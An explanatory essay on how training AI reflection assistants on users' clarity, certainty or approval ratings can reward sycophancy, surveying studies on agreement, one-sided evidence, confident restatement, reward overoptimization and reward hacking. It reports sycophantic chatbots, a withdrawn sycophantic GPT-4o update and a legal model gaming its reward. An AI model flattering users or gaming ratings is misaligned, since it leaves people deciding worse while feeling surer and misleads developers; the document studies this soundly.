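# Training AI reflection assistants on users' ratings of their own clarity and certainty

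## What reflection assistants are for and how a clarity rating becomes a target

A reflection assistant is an AI system that helps a person deliberate about a decision, or about what they value, without deciding for them. A few are research prototypes, but more often a general chatbot takes on the role when someone asks it a "Should I" question. The obvious way to tell whether a conversation helped is to ask the user for a clarity rating, which is a self-report of how clear, certain or confident they now feel. Developers can also record approval signals, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a satisfaction score, which measure the user's reaction to the assistant rather than their state of mind about the decision. They can train the assistant to earn higher scores of either kind, or release whichever version earned them. The worry is that this will favor behavior that raises the scores without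 improving the decision, or while making it worse.

People already bring such questions to chatbots in large numbers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on a random sample of a million conversations with its assistant, Claude. Roughly 6% of the conversations left after filtering for unique users came from people who wanted a view on what to do in their own lives, and about a quarter of those concerned work and careers. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh pros and cons rather than give an answer. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, from the research organization Forethought, adds that an AI adviser should say plainly when it disagrees but still leave the decision to the user.

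Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, built an assistant for this purpose alone that only asks questions. The user first writes down, unaided, everything they think about the decision. A language model then sorts those thoughts into feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience, and counts the reasons or details attached to each. At every turn, the program either asks about a category the user has neglected or asks for more on a thought with little detail. It tells users who want an opinion that it cannot give advice. The researchers tested it against a simpler question-asking agent on 128 people facing a big life decision, such as quitting a job or caring for a family member. Ten participants complained that they got only questions or said they had expected advice. Before the session, while they were still making up their minds, participants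 gave their clarity a median rating of 4 on a five-point scale.

### A running example

Suppose Ruth, who is 54, has a permanent post in a county records office. Her father has early Parkinson's disease and lives alone two hours away. She is wondering whether to resign and move in with him, but she could also ask for unpaid leave, go part-time, pay for help, or press her brother to do more. She doesn't know whether her employer grants carers' leave, how resigning now would affect her pension, how her father's doctors expect his illness to progress, or even whether he wants her there. She also has conflicting reasons to weigh, including a promise she made to her late mother, her dread of being poor at 75, and her liking for her job.

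One evening Ruth talks all this over with a reflection assistant for forty minutes. When a rating screen appears at the end, she presses 4 out of 5 for how clear she feels about her decision. The database stores the same 4 whether she pressed it because she had learned that unpaid leave exists and realized that the promise to her mother never required her to resign, or because the assistant had warmly told her that she had known the answer all along.

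### Deciding well and feeling clear

The builder wants the conversation to help the user deliberate well, which means understanding the options, weighing what matters to her, and choosing in line with it. A clarity rating is a measurable proxy for that goal.

Deliberation quality does not depend on how things turn out. If Ruth moves in and her father dies within a month, she may still have decided well. She can also deliberate well and end up with different values from the ones she started with. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use can weaken people's own judgment, offers a workable rule for such cases. Its coding instructions do not count it as distortion when an AI system helps someone articulate values they already held but had not fully examined. They also exempt a real change of mind, provided the user has thought the new view through and feels that it is their own.

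People are not very good at judging how thoroughly they have thought something through. In *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 40 people wrote out their thoughts on a large decision, such as whether to have children, and then rated how many factors they had covered and how deeply. The average ratings were 3.9 out of 5 for breadth and 4.0 for depth. Coders then labelled each thought by type, using seven types that included beliefs, feelings, foreseen difficulties and other people's perspectives, and noted whether the writer had elaborated on it. The average text included 3.2 of the seven types, and about four in five participants had elaborated on fewer than half of their thoughts.

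These ratings measured thoroughness, not clarity, and a 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to a fixed share of elaborated thoughts. People may also think more than they type in fifteen minutes. More tellingly, the ratings varied little. By far the most common answer to both questions was 4, although some texts contained only one type of thought with no elaboration and others covered six types. A builder with only those ratings could hardly have told the texts apart.

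Long before chatbots, medical researchers met the same difficulty in studying patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos and web tools for choices where no treatment is plainly best. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* (Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, 2013) separates the decision process from decision quality. Measures of the process include whether patients feel informed and feel clear about their values. Decision quality covers whether patients can answer factual questions correctly, whether their expectations are realistic, and whether their choice agrees with what matters most to them. Of the 86 trials reviewed, 56 asked whether patients felt clear about their values and 59 tested factual knowledge, but only 13 checked whether values and choice agreed. Six of those 13 still relied partly on self-report, because they used an index that generally included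 the patient's own sense of having clear values.

The best-known measure of these feelings is the Decisional Conflict Scale, which 47 of the 86 trials used. *User Manual* (O'Connor, 1993) lists its 16 statements, including "I feel sure about what to choose" and "This decision is easy for me to make". The patient marks each from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), and the scorer averages the marks and multiplies by 25 to get a score from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extreme conflict). A patient who marks "agree" for every statement scores 25. Subscales cover feeling informed, clear about values, supported, certain, and satisfied with the choice. Scores below 25 are associated with carrying out decisions, and scores above 37.5 with delay or feeling unsure.

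Scores on the scale do carry information about what people know. O'Connor's manual cites a study in which people were three times more likely to fail a knowledge test for each extra unit of conflict. Good decision aids also tend to make people both feel better informed and know more. In the trials that Sepucha and colleagues summarize, aids lowered the feeling of being uninformed by about 6 points out of 100 and raised knowledge scores by about 14. Van Weert, van Munster and colleagues (2016) found both effects among older adults in their review, *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions*, which included two aids for people caring or deciding for someone with dementia.

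But how clear people feel can differ from how well they decide. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, found that an exercise for clarifying values improved the match between people's values and their choices but left them feeling no clearer and no less conflicted. A developer who went by felt clarity alone would have discarded the exercise. The opposite mistake is to assume that people who feel good about a decision have made a good one. Mohamed-Ahmed, Rantell and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Making in Refractory Overactive Bladder*, gave a decision aid to 25 women who were choosing a treatment, found low conflict in all of them, and took this to suggest that the aid had supported high-quality decision-making. The aid may well have been good, but the scores can't establish that, because the study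 had no control group and did not test what the women knew.

### Why a builder would use the rating anyway

A clarity rating takes one tap, and developers get it before the user closes the window. A knowledge test takes more work because someone has to write it, usually from scratch. Of the 59 knowledge measures that Sepucha and colleagues found, 36 were written for the trial that used them. Nobody has written a test on the leave policy of Ruth's employer and the course of her father's illness. Developers could instead ask her in a year whether she regrets her choice, but by then they will have replaced the assistant several times.

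There is also a principled reason to train on users' ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) argue that the expert annotators who normally judge a chatbot's replies follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share users' priorities, so it is better to use feedback from the users themselves. The team chose heart reactions because users leave enough of them, they are easy to interpret, and people who left more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using the product in their second week. They describe the hearts as practical proxies and do not claim to measure true satisfaction. But their evidence of long-term value is that people came back, and Ruth may have no reason to come back if the conversation went well.

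The argument for relying on the user's own view is strong in a case like Ruth's, because no annotator can say how much a promise to her mother should weigh against her pension. It is weaker for the other half of deliberation quality, because Ruth's authority over what matters to her doesn't extend to the pension rules. A single question about how clear she feels doesn't separate her values from her understanding of those rules.

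### From the rating to the assistant's behavior

The first route is training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgments of its responses and use them to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge new responses. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers need the reward model because training requires far more scores than people could supply. Lambert calls the resulting reward at best a proxy objective.

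Han and colleagues did this with reactions from real users of Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so they assembled a million examples in which a tenth had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive one, given the conversation so far. They then trained three versions of a larger model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was zero in the first, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. With live users, the second version drew 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the third drew 28% more than the first. The third version's helpfulness score also fell the most.

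To train Ruth's assistant, the company would store her transcript and her rating of 4, along with many thousands of others. A reward model would learn to predict which conversations end in 4s and 5s. During training, the assistant would draft several replies to a message like hers, and the update would favor the draft with the highest predicted clarity. Whether Ruth ever found out about unpaid leave would affect training only to the extent that it affected ratings.

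No one appears to have published an experiment that trains an assistant this way on clarity ratings, so the Meta result applies only in part. It shows that the method works with a sparse, one-tap signal from ordinary users, but it can't show which habits an assistant would learn from clarity ratings, because a heart is a user's reaction to a single chatbot reply, while Ruth's 4 is about herself and covers forty minutes of conversation.

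The second route doesn't require training on ratings. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the averages. If version B of the assistant gets a mean clarity rating of 4.2 and version A gets 3.9, the company releases B to everyone, and the next candidate has to score higher than B. Each test has a weaker effect than thousands of training steps because it only chooses among a few finished versions, but every test favors higher ratings, so the effects accumulate from release to release. Companies can also select versions this way before any user tries them. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten earlier model versions, and they recommend using that score, together with other checks, to decide what to release.

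Both routes were at work in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Before launch, the company ran a small A/B test that looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, but withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with people and validated them when it should have challenged them. The company believes the thumbs data contributed in combination with other simultaneous changes, so the case doesn't isolate the signal's effect. Although these signals measured approval rather than clarity,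 the case shows that user ratings can influence both training and the decision to release a model, even when testers have raised concerns.

This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. It is usually stated as "a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure." A hospital that tries to shorten patients' stays, for example, may start sending people home too early, and then length of stay is no longer a guide to how well it treats them. This can happen without anyone cheating, even if the measure was a good one at the start. The decision-aid trials found a link between feeling clear and knowing more, but they tested leaflets and videos that nobody had tuned, over thousands of rounds, to make patients feel clear, so the link may not hold for an assistant trained on clarity ratings.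 Before such training, Ruth's rating of 4 is modest evidence that the conversation helped her. Afterwards, it is also evidence that the assistant has become good at getting 4s, and how strongly it still suggests that the conversation helped depends on what else, besides better deliberation, can raise her rating from 3 to 4.

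## What raises a clarity rating besides better deliberation

Ruth's rating might rise from 3 to 4 because she learned about unpaid leave, or because she sorted her priorities and realized that poverty at 75 frightens her more than a year of long drives. Learning and sorting priorities are both part of deliberating well, but either can also leave her rating unchanged or lower it. For example, she may become less sure if she learns that the pension figures are worse than she feared.

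An assistant can also raise a user's clarity rating by reassuring her that she will be fine whatever she picks, or by agreeing with the option she already leans towards. If she is deciding whether to move in with her father, it can list the benefits and leave out the drawbacks. Or it can restate something she said hesitantly ("I suppose I've always thought family comes first") as "Family comes first for you", which sounds like a conclusion she has reached.

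These four are sometimes useful. Reassurance may help someone who is too frightened to open the letter from the pension office. One-sided facts can still inform Ruth, although they distort the comparison between her options. A restatement gives her a chance to correct a misunderstanding. Agreement is useful when it comes from an adviser who would have said so if they disagreed. But if the assistant would have agreed just as readily with a plan to stay in her job, its agreement is no evidence of which plan is better. Ruth can't tell from one conversation whether it would have, because she never sees what it would have said if she had leaned the other way.

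### Agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side. The researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, keeping only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, eleven leading models affirmed what the writer had done in 51% of these cases.

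The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the one most like using a reflection assistant, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. People who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologize, take the initiative or change their behavior. They also rated the quality of the chatbot's responses almost half a point higher, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again.

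In the other two experiments, people read a single reply to a dilemma and imagined that it was their own. The endorsing reply raised their sense of being right by 2.0 points in one experiment and 1.5 in the other. Neither making the reply warm and chatty rather than neutral nor telling people that a human had written it had a detectable effect on how right they felt, although they trusted a supposed human more. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. One possible reason is that the endorsing replies were less likely to bring up the other person's point of view.

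These numbers don't predict what would happen to Ruth's rating, because feeling in the right about an old quarrel is different from feeling clear about a pending decision. The chatbots either endorsed or disapproved, so the gap between them may owe as much to disapproval lowering people's conviction as to endorsement raising it. The researchers tried neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval. In their 2025 preprint, which covered two of the three experiments, they give the example of a user who states an opinion and asks what to do next. If the chatbot simply offers suggestions, it has in effect accepted the opinion.

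That is awkward for an assistant that tries to stay neutral. Suppose Ruth says that her brother has never helped, and the assistant moves on to her options for taking leave. She may well take this to mean that the point about her brother is settled. Asking him to do more is one of her options, but she is less likely to try it if she ends the conversation more certain that he is at fault.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did include an unmodified chatbot for comparison. They ran GPT-5.4-mini as four personas. The baseline persona had no special instructions. The objective persona was instructed to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The soft-sycophantic persona looked for what was reasonable in the user's view and criticized only gently. The hard-sycophantic persona put agreement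 ahead of accuracy.

| Persona | Validated the user | Accepted the user's framing | Correct after repeated challenges | Discussions that lowered confidence | Gain in email score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 20% | 82% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 78% | 50% | 60% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94% | 59% | 45% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94% | 72% | 9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

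The first three columns of figures come from benchmarks without human participants. For the third, a simulated user kept pressing the chatbot to accept a wrong answer. Without that pressure, all four personas scored 53% or 54% on a general-knowledge test, so the instructions changed how easily the model gave way but not what it knew. In another benchmark, the chatbot chooses between two answers after the user has stated a view. The objective persona sided with the user 55% of the time, the baseline 72% and the hard-sycophantic persona 90%. A chatbot that ignored the user's view would side with them about 50% of the time.

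Another benchmark presents each quarrel twice, once from each side. The hard-sycophantic persona told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 63% of 1,591 quarrels, compared with 25% for the baseline and 19% for the objective persona. A user who hears "you did nothing wrong" from a chatbot that would say the same to their opponent learns very little, even if they feel better.

Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the personas, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. On average, people rated their satisfaction with the objective persona 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the baseline, and they also rated it lower on respect and trust. The two sycophantic personas scored no better than the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already quite sycophantic. The instructions didn't separate disagreement from tone, so people may have disliked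 how the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

The study also asked people how confident they were in their opinions, which is closer to a clarity rating than satisfaction is. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the average change did not differ detectably between personas. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. That difference is statistically significant, though the overall test across the four personas narrowly misses the usual threshold after Naveed and Fain correct for the number of outcomes they tested (p = 0.056). Confidence also fell more often with the hard-sycophantic persona than with the baseline, so agreement alone can't explain the pattern.

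The outcomes hardly differed between personas. People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, at similar rates for every persona. In a second study, 198 other people drafted two emails, got feedback from a persona and revised them. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but a language model's grades for the final emails showed no detectable difference in quality. A builder who chose between these assistants by satisfaction would reject the objective one, and nothing in the emails or opinions shows that this choice would leave users worse off. However, the emails were short and fairly easy, there were about fifty people per persona, and the satisfaction ratings came from different people doing a different task. An accurate assistant has more room to make a difference when it gives advice about something like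 a pension.

### One-sided evidence

Agreeing with someone usually involves both praising their view and supplying reasons for it. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, some with one instructed to question them, and some with one given no instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

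Across the experiments, the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones did the opposite. The third experiment, with 1,183 people, compared chatbots that supplied facts on one side with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

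If this carries over to personal decisions, a thumbs-up would mostly reward an assistant for making Ruth feel good about her view, while a rating of her certainty would mostly reward it for choosing which facts to mention. The selective assistant is harder to catch because everything it tells her may be true. Asking her whether it was balanced probably wouldn't help, since Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

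The result fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm tone alone did not change people's sense of being right. In practice, warmth and agreement may be hard to separate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that warmth training raised models' error rates by 11 percentage points when users stated a wrong belief. Also, most Americans already have an opinion on gun control, whereas Ruth is still making her decision. She might be easier or harder to push towards certainty than someone defending a settled view, and we can't tell which from experiments on political attitudes.

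### Why a careful reasoner would be misled too

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that even a person with no wish to be flattered would end up too certain. The model's user weighs evidence perfectly, by Bayes' rule, but is wrong about where the evidence comes from.

The user has seen some initial data, d₀, and gives each possible explanation, or hypothesis h, a probability p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h*, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the chatbot about it. The chatbot replies with a new example, d₁, and she updates:

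p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

A hypothesis becomes more probable to the user if it made the new example likely, and less probable if it made the example unlikely. An honest chatbot ignores the user's hypothesis, h*, and draws its examples from the world. After enough examples, she settles on the hypothesis that best predicts what the world produces, which is the true one if she has considered it. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from p(d | h*), so it shows her what she would expect to see if she were right, but she assumes the examples are drawn from the world.

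Suppose a hidden rule governs sets of three numbers, and 2-4-6 obeys it. Many users each give a 60% probability to "goes up by two" and 40% to the only alternative, "all even", which is the true rule. If the rule were "goes up by two", every example would go up by two, whereas under "all even" a quarter of them do.

A user who tells the sycophantic chatbot that her hypothesis is "goes up by two" gets an example such as 8-10-12. Her probability for the hypothesis rises from 60% to 86%, since 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.86. Two more such examples raise it to 96% and then 99%, even though the hypothesis is wrong. An honest chatbot would show her three such examples in a row only one time in 64, and any other example, such as 2-8-14, would rule out her hypothesis.

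After one reply, the 60% of users who said "goes up by two" give that rule a probability of 86%. Of the 40% who said "all even", a quarter see an example that goes up by two and also move to 86%, while the rest drop to zero. The average across all users is 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.86, or about 60%, which is where they began. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average always stays the same. Averaging over the hypotheses that users might state produces the same sum as the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and leave the original probabilities. As a group, the users have learned nothing about the rule, although many of them are now much surer of a wrong answer. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents another formal model in which a sycophantic chatbot misleads an ideally rational user.

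Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with this same puzzle, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants saw 2-4-6, typed their guess at the rule to a chatbot built on GPT-5.1, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The chatbot then showed them another set of numbers, and they did this for three rounds.

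When the chatbot had instructions to show sets that fitted the guess, 8.4% of people found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points on average. With an ordinary chatbot with no instructions about which numbers to choose, 5.9% found it and confidence rose by 5.4 points. When the chatbot picked sets that contradicted the guess, 14.1% found it and confidence fell by 20.6 points. When the sets were random even numbers, unrelated to the guess, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points.

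Some of these differences are uncertain. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance, and more people dropped out of the random group before the final rating than any other group (16%, against 2% in the confirming group). But the difference between the ordinary chatbot and the random numbers is large on both measures. A company that chose its assistant by users' final confidence would have rejected the version that helped five times as many people find the answer.

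The ratings here are closer to a clarity rating than anything in the other experiments, because people judged their own current answer and an answer key existed. But the task was a number puzzle about even numbers that took most people about five minutes. It involved no personal obligations, such as keeping a promise or looking after a father, so it can't show how an assistant affects someone's sense of what matters to her. It is a fair model of the factual half of Ruth's problem. If she suspects that leave is impossible and asks the assistant about it, she needs to hear about the carers who got leave as well as those who didn't.

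### Hearing your own words back

There is much less evidence that confident restatement raises clarity ratings. Kim (2026) argues in *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* that chatbots often return a user's words in a more polished and confident form, and suggests that a ready-made summary may cut short the user's own search for the right words. Kim draws on *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which labelled the behavior of users and chatbots in 391,562 messages and classed 36% of the chatbots' messages as reflective summaries.

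Moore and colleagues counted something narrower than what Kim describes. Their coding instructions cover messages that restate what the user said to show understanding, and exclude interpretations that add new content. Neutral paraphrases therefore count, even if they sound no more confident than the original. A language model labelled the messages, and when human raters checked nine that it had marked as reflective summaries, a majority agreed with the label on only three. Praise and encouragement were more common, appearing in 65% of chatbot messages, and easier to identify, with raters confirming 15 of 18.

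Moore and colleagues describe something like confident restatement, based on their own reading of the logs. The chatbots often rephrased a user's idea, extended it, and told the user that it was unique and had grand implications. When one user mused that an inability to feel stillness might count against an AI being sentient, the chatbot called this a huge potential angle for research and philosophy. After such a reply, the user may not notice which parts of the extended idea were their own.

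These conversations come from 19 people whose chatbot use had, by their own or their family's account, harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and all the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, so the conversations don't represent ordinary reflection. No one asked these users how clear or certain they felt after each message, so the study can't show that restatement raised their certainty. It shows that restating and praising are frequent in conversations that went badly, but they may be just as frequent in conversations that went well.

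Counsellors often restate what clients tell them, as Kim acknowledges, but they then pause, which gives the client a chance to disagree. If the assistant tells Ruth "Family comes first for you" and goes straight on to discussing removal vans, she has to interrupt to take it back. Following the restatement with a question, such as whether it would still be true if she had to sell her house, lets her test it.

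### When people should feel surer

A rise in certainty can be justified. In Batista and Griffiths's model, the user with the honest chatbot also ends up nearly certain, and she is right to be. Among their participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the contradicting one. That rise was a mistake because the participants' answer was wrong. The other experiments had no correct answer to check against. An opinion on the four-day week can't be marked correct, and no outsider judged who had been at fault in the conflicts discussed in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations. Some of the people who felt more in the right afterward may have been in the right and may have needed someone to tell them.

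Doubt can be misplaced in the same way. The large drop in confidence among people who saw random numbers was mostly appropriate, since about 70% of them still had the wrong rule, but an assistant could produce the same drop by raising objections at random. If Ruth learns that she can take a year's leave and that her father would love to have her there, she should feel surer than before, and an assistant that talked her back down to a 3 would not have helped her.

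## Why optimizing a partly valid rating can make it misleading

Reassurance and better deliberation can both raise a clarity rating, so in the simplest case, training on that rating produces some of each. Users end up worse off as ratings rise only if something links the higher ratings to a loss.

### Choosing the best of sixteen drafts

Write a response's rating as

R = U + P

where U is the real gain in deliberation quality and P is the lift from reassurance, each measured from its average. Suppose that U and P vary independently, each along a bell curve with a variance of 1. The assistant drafts 16 responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest R. Researchers call this best-of-n sampling.

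The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. R has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41 and the winning response has an expected R of about 2.5. Half of that is U, because U and P contribute equally to the variation in R. The rating therefore makes the gain look twice as large as it is, but the user still gets 1.25 more U, on average, than from a random draft. If the developer could observe U and select on it directly, the user would get 1.77 more.

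Selecting harder keeps helping. The best of 1,000 drafts has an expected R of 4.6 and a U of 2.3. Even if reassurance varied much more than real gain, with a variance of 4, the best of 16 would still bring a U of about 0.8. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the general rule for bell curves:

E[U | R = r] = r × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(P))

The left side is the expected real gain from a response with rating r. It is a fixed fraction of r, so it rises with the rating. If true quality falls instead, either the error distribution has a different shape or another mechanism is causing the fall.

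If every user adds a point out of politeness, all the ratings are too high, but the developer still picks the same response. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a constant error like this to show that an inaccurate measure can still be safe to optimize.

### When reassurance takes the place of examination

Ruth does lose something if reassurance uses up the conversation. Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the argument over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach what the tests covered.

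Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a home-remodeling contractor shows when the opponents would be right. The contractor divides his time between work the owner can't measure, such as attention to detail, and finishing on schedule, which she can measure. He cares only about the total time he works, not how it is divided. For a fixed wage, he will do a reasonable amount of work and divide it as she asks. But if she adds even a small bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on meeting the schedule pays more than an hour spent on detail, so he moves all his time to the schedule. They assume that a job done without care is worthless to the owner, so she does best to offer no bonus.

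The result is this extreme because the contractor's hours are perfectly interchangeable between the two tasks. When doing one task makes the other easier, the case for a bonus is stronger. For example, a clear explanation of the pension rules might calm Ruth as well as inform her, which would give an assistant trained to calm her a reason to explain them.

A language model has no wages or working hours, but its replies are still limited because Ruth has only one evening. In an invented example, the conversation has room for 20 replies, and without any of them she would give a rating of 3. Each reply that examines an option, such as unpaid leave or asking her brother, adds 0.05 to her final rating. Each reassuring reply adds 0.08 but teaches her nothing.

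| Replies examining options | Replies reassuring her | Final rating (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 14 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 0 | 20 | 4.6 |

Suppose the untrained assistant behaves as in the second row. The rating is partly valid, since every examining reply raises it. But replacing an examining reply with a reassuring one raises it by another 0.03, so training continues until it has replaced them all. The rating goes up by about 0.4, and Ruth never hears about unpaid leave. If each reassuring reply had added 0.04 instead of 0.08, the same training would have produced an assistant that only examined her options.

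The result then depends on which kind of reply raises the rating more per turn. In the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used, the examples that helped people most also lowered their confidence most, which gives some reason to worry. If examining a user's thinking lowers the rating, even weak reassurance will score higher.

In practice, the tenth reassuring reply probably does less than the first. If both effects grew with the square root of the number of replies, still in the ratio of 8 to 5, the highest rating would come from about 14 reassuring replies and 6 examining ones, so examination would decrease but not disappear. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves a general version of this for AI systems with limited effort to spend. These systems put less effort than would be ideal into qualities that the evaluation doesn't cover, and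 can put too much into those it does. The paper gives sycophancy as an example of too much effort. If raters struggle to tell correct but uncomfortable answers from pleasing wrong ones, the reward model gives user satisfaction too much weight.

Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable, but their proof compares the trained system with an ideal one, not with the same system before training. An assistant could therefore fall short of the ideal and still have improved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a harsher conclusion by assuming that the measure leaves out some of the things people value. If the optimization converges, it drives those things to their minimum. A clarity rating reflects examination in general, but it may leave out particular questions. If Ruth never wonders whether her father wants her there, her rating won't drop when the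 assistant skips that question.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this kind of decline. They couldn't afford enough human judgments, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It marked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the scores the gold model gave its responses.

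To express how far the language model had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response that the optimized model gives, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the response is than it was at the start, and then averages over responses. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score G, counted from zero at the start:

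Best-of-n sampling: G = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. α sets how steeply true quality climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the curve bends more gently. The small reward model's own score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d.

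In the example of the sixteen drafts, U would also rise roughly in proportion to d, so it has an α but no β. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to responses unlike any that the reward model learned from. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and more training data also improved the gold scores. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

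Training an assistant on clarity ratings can leave two gaps, and this experiment covers only the one between predicted and actual ratings. The gold score stands for the ratings people would actually give, such as the number Ruth would press, and the small reward model's score is a prediction of it. A falling gold curve would mean that real clarity ratings were dropping while predicted ones rose, which a company would notice at its next A/B test. The second gap is between the number Ruth presses and how well she has deliberated. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between people's labels and what they want. Better reward models narrow the first gap, but a perfect predictor of Ruth's ratings would still score the twenty reassuring replies higher.

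### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Others have found the same curve in different settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula fit well, although a simple quadratic in d fit about as well. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of best-of-n sampling on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n grew. A correction that made the selection more cautious removed the fall.

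But the curve doesn't always rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. As *Optimizing the Score* points out, the same analysis also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports something close to immediate decline in a model trained on legal questions. After 15, 30 and 45 training steps, the model's accuracy on held-out questions was 50%, 44% and 33%, while the proxy reward rose. On a larger test, the trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4. Its answers contained more citations and legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

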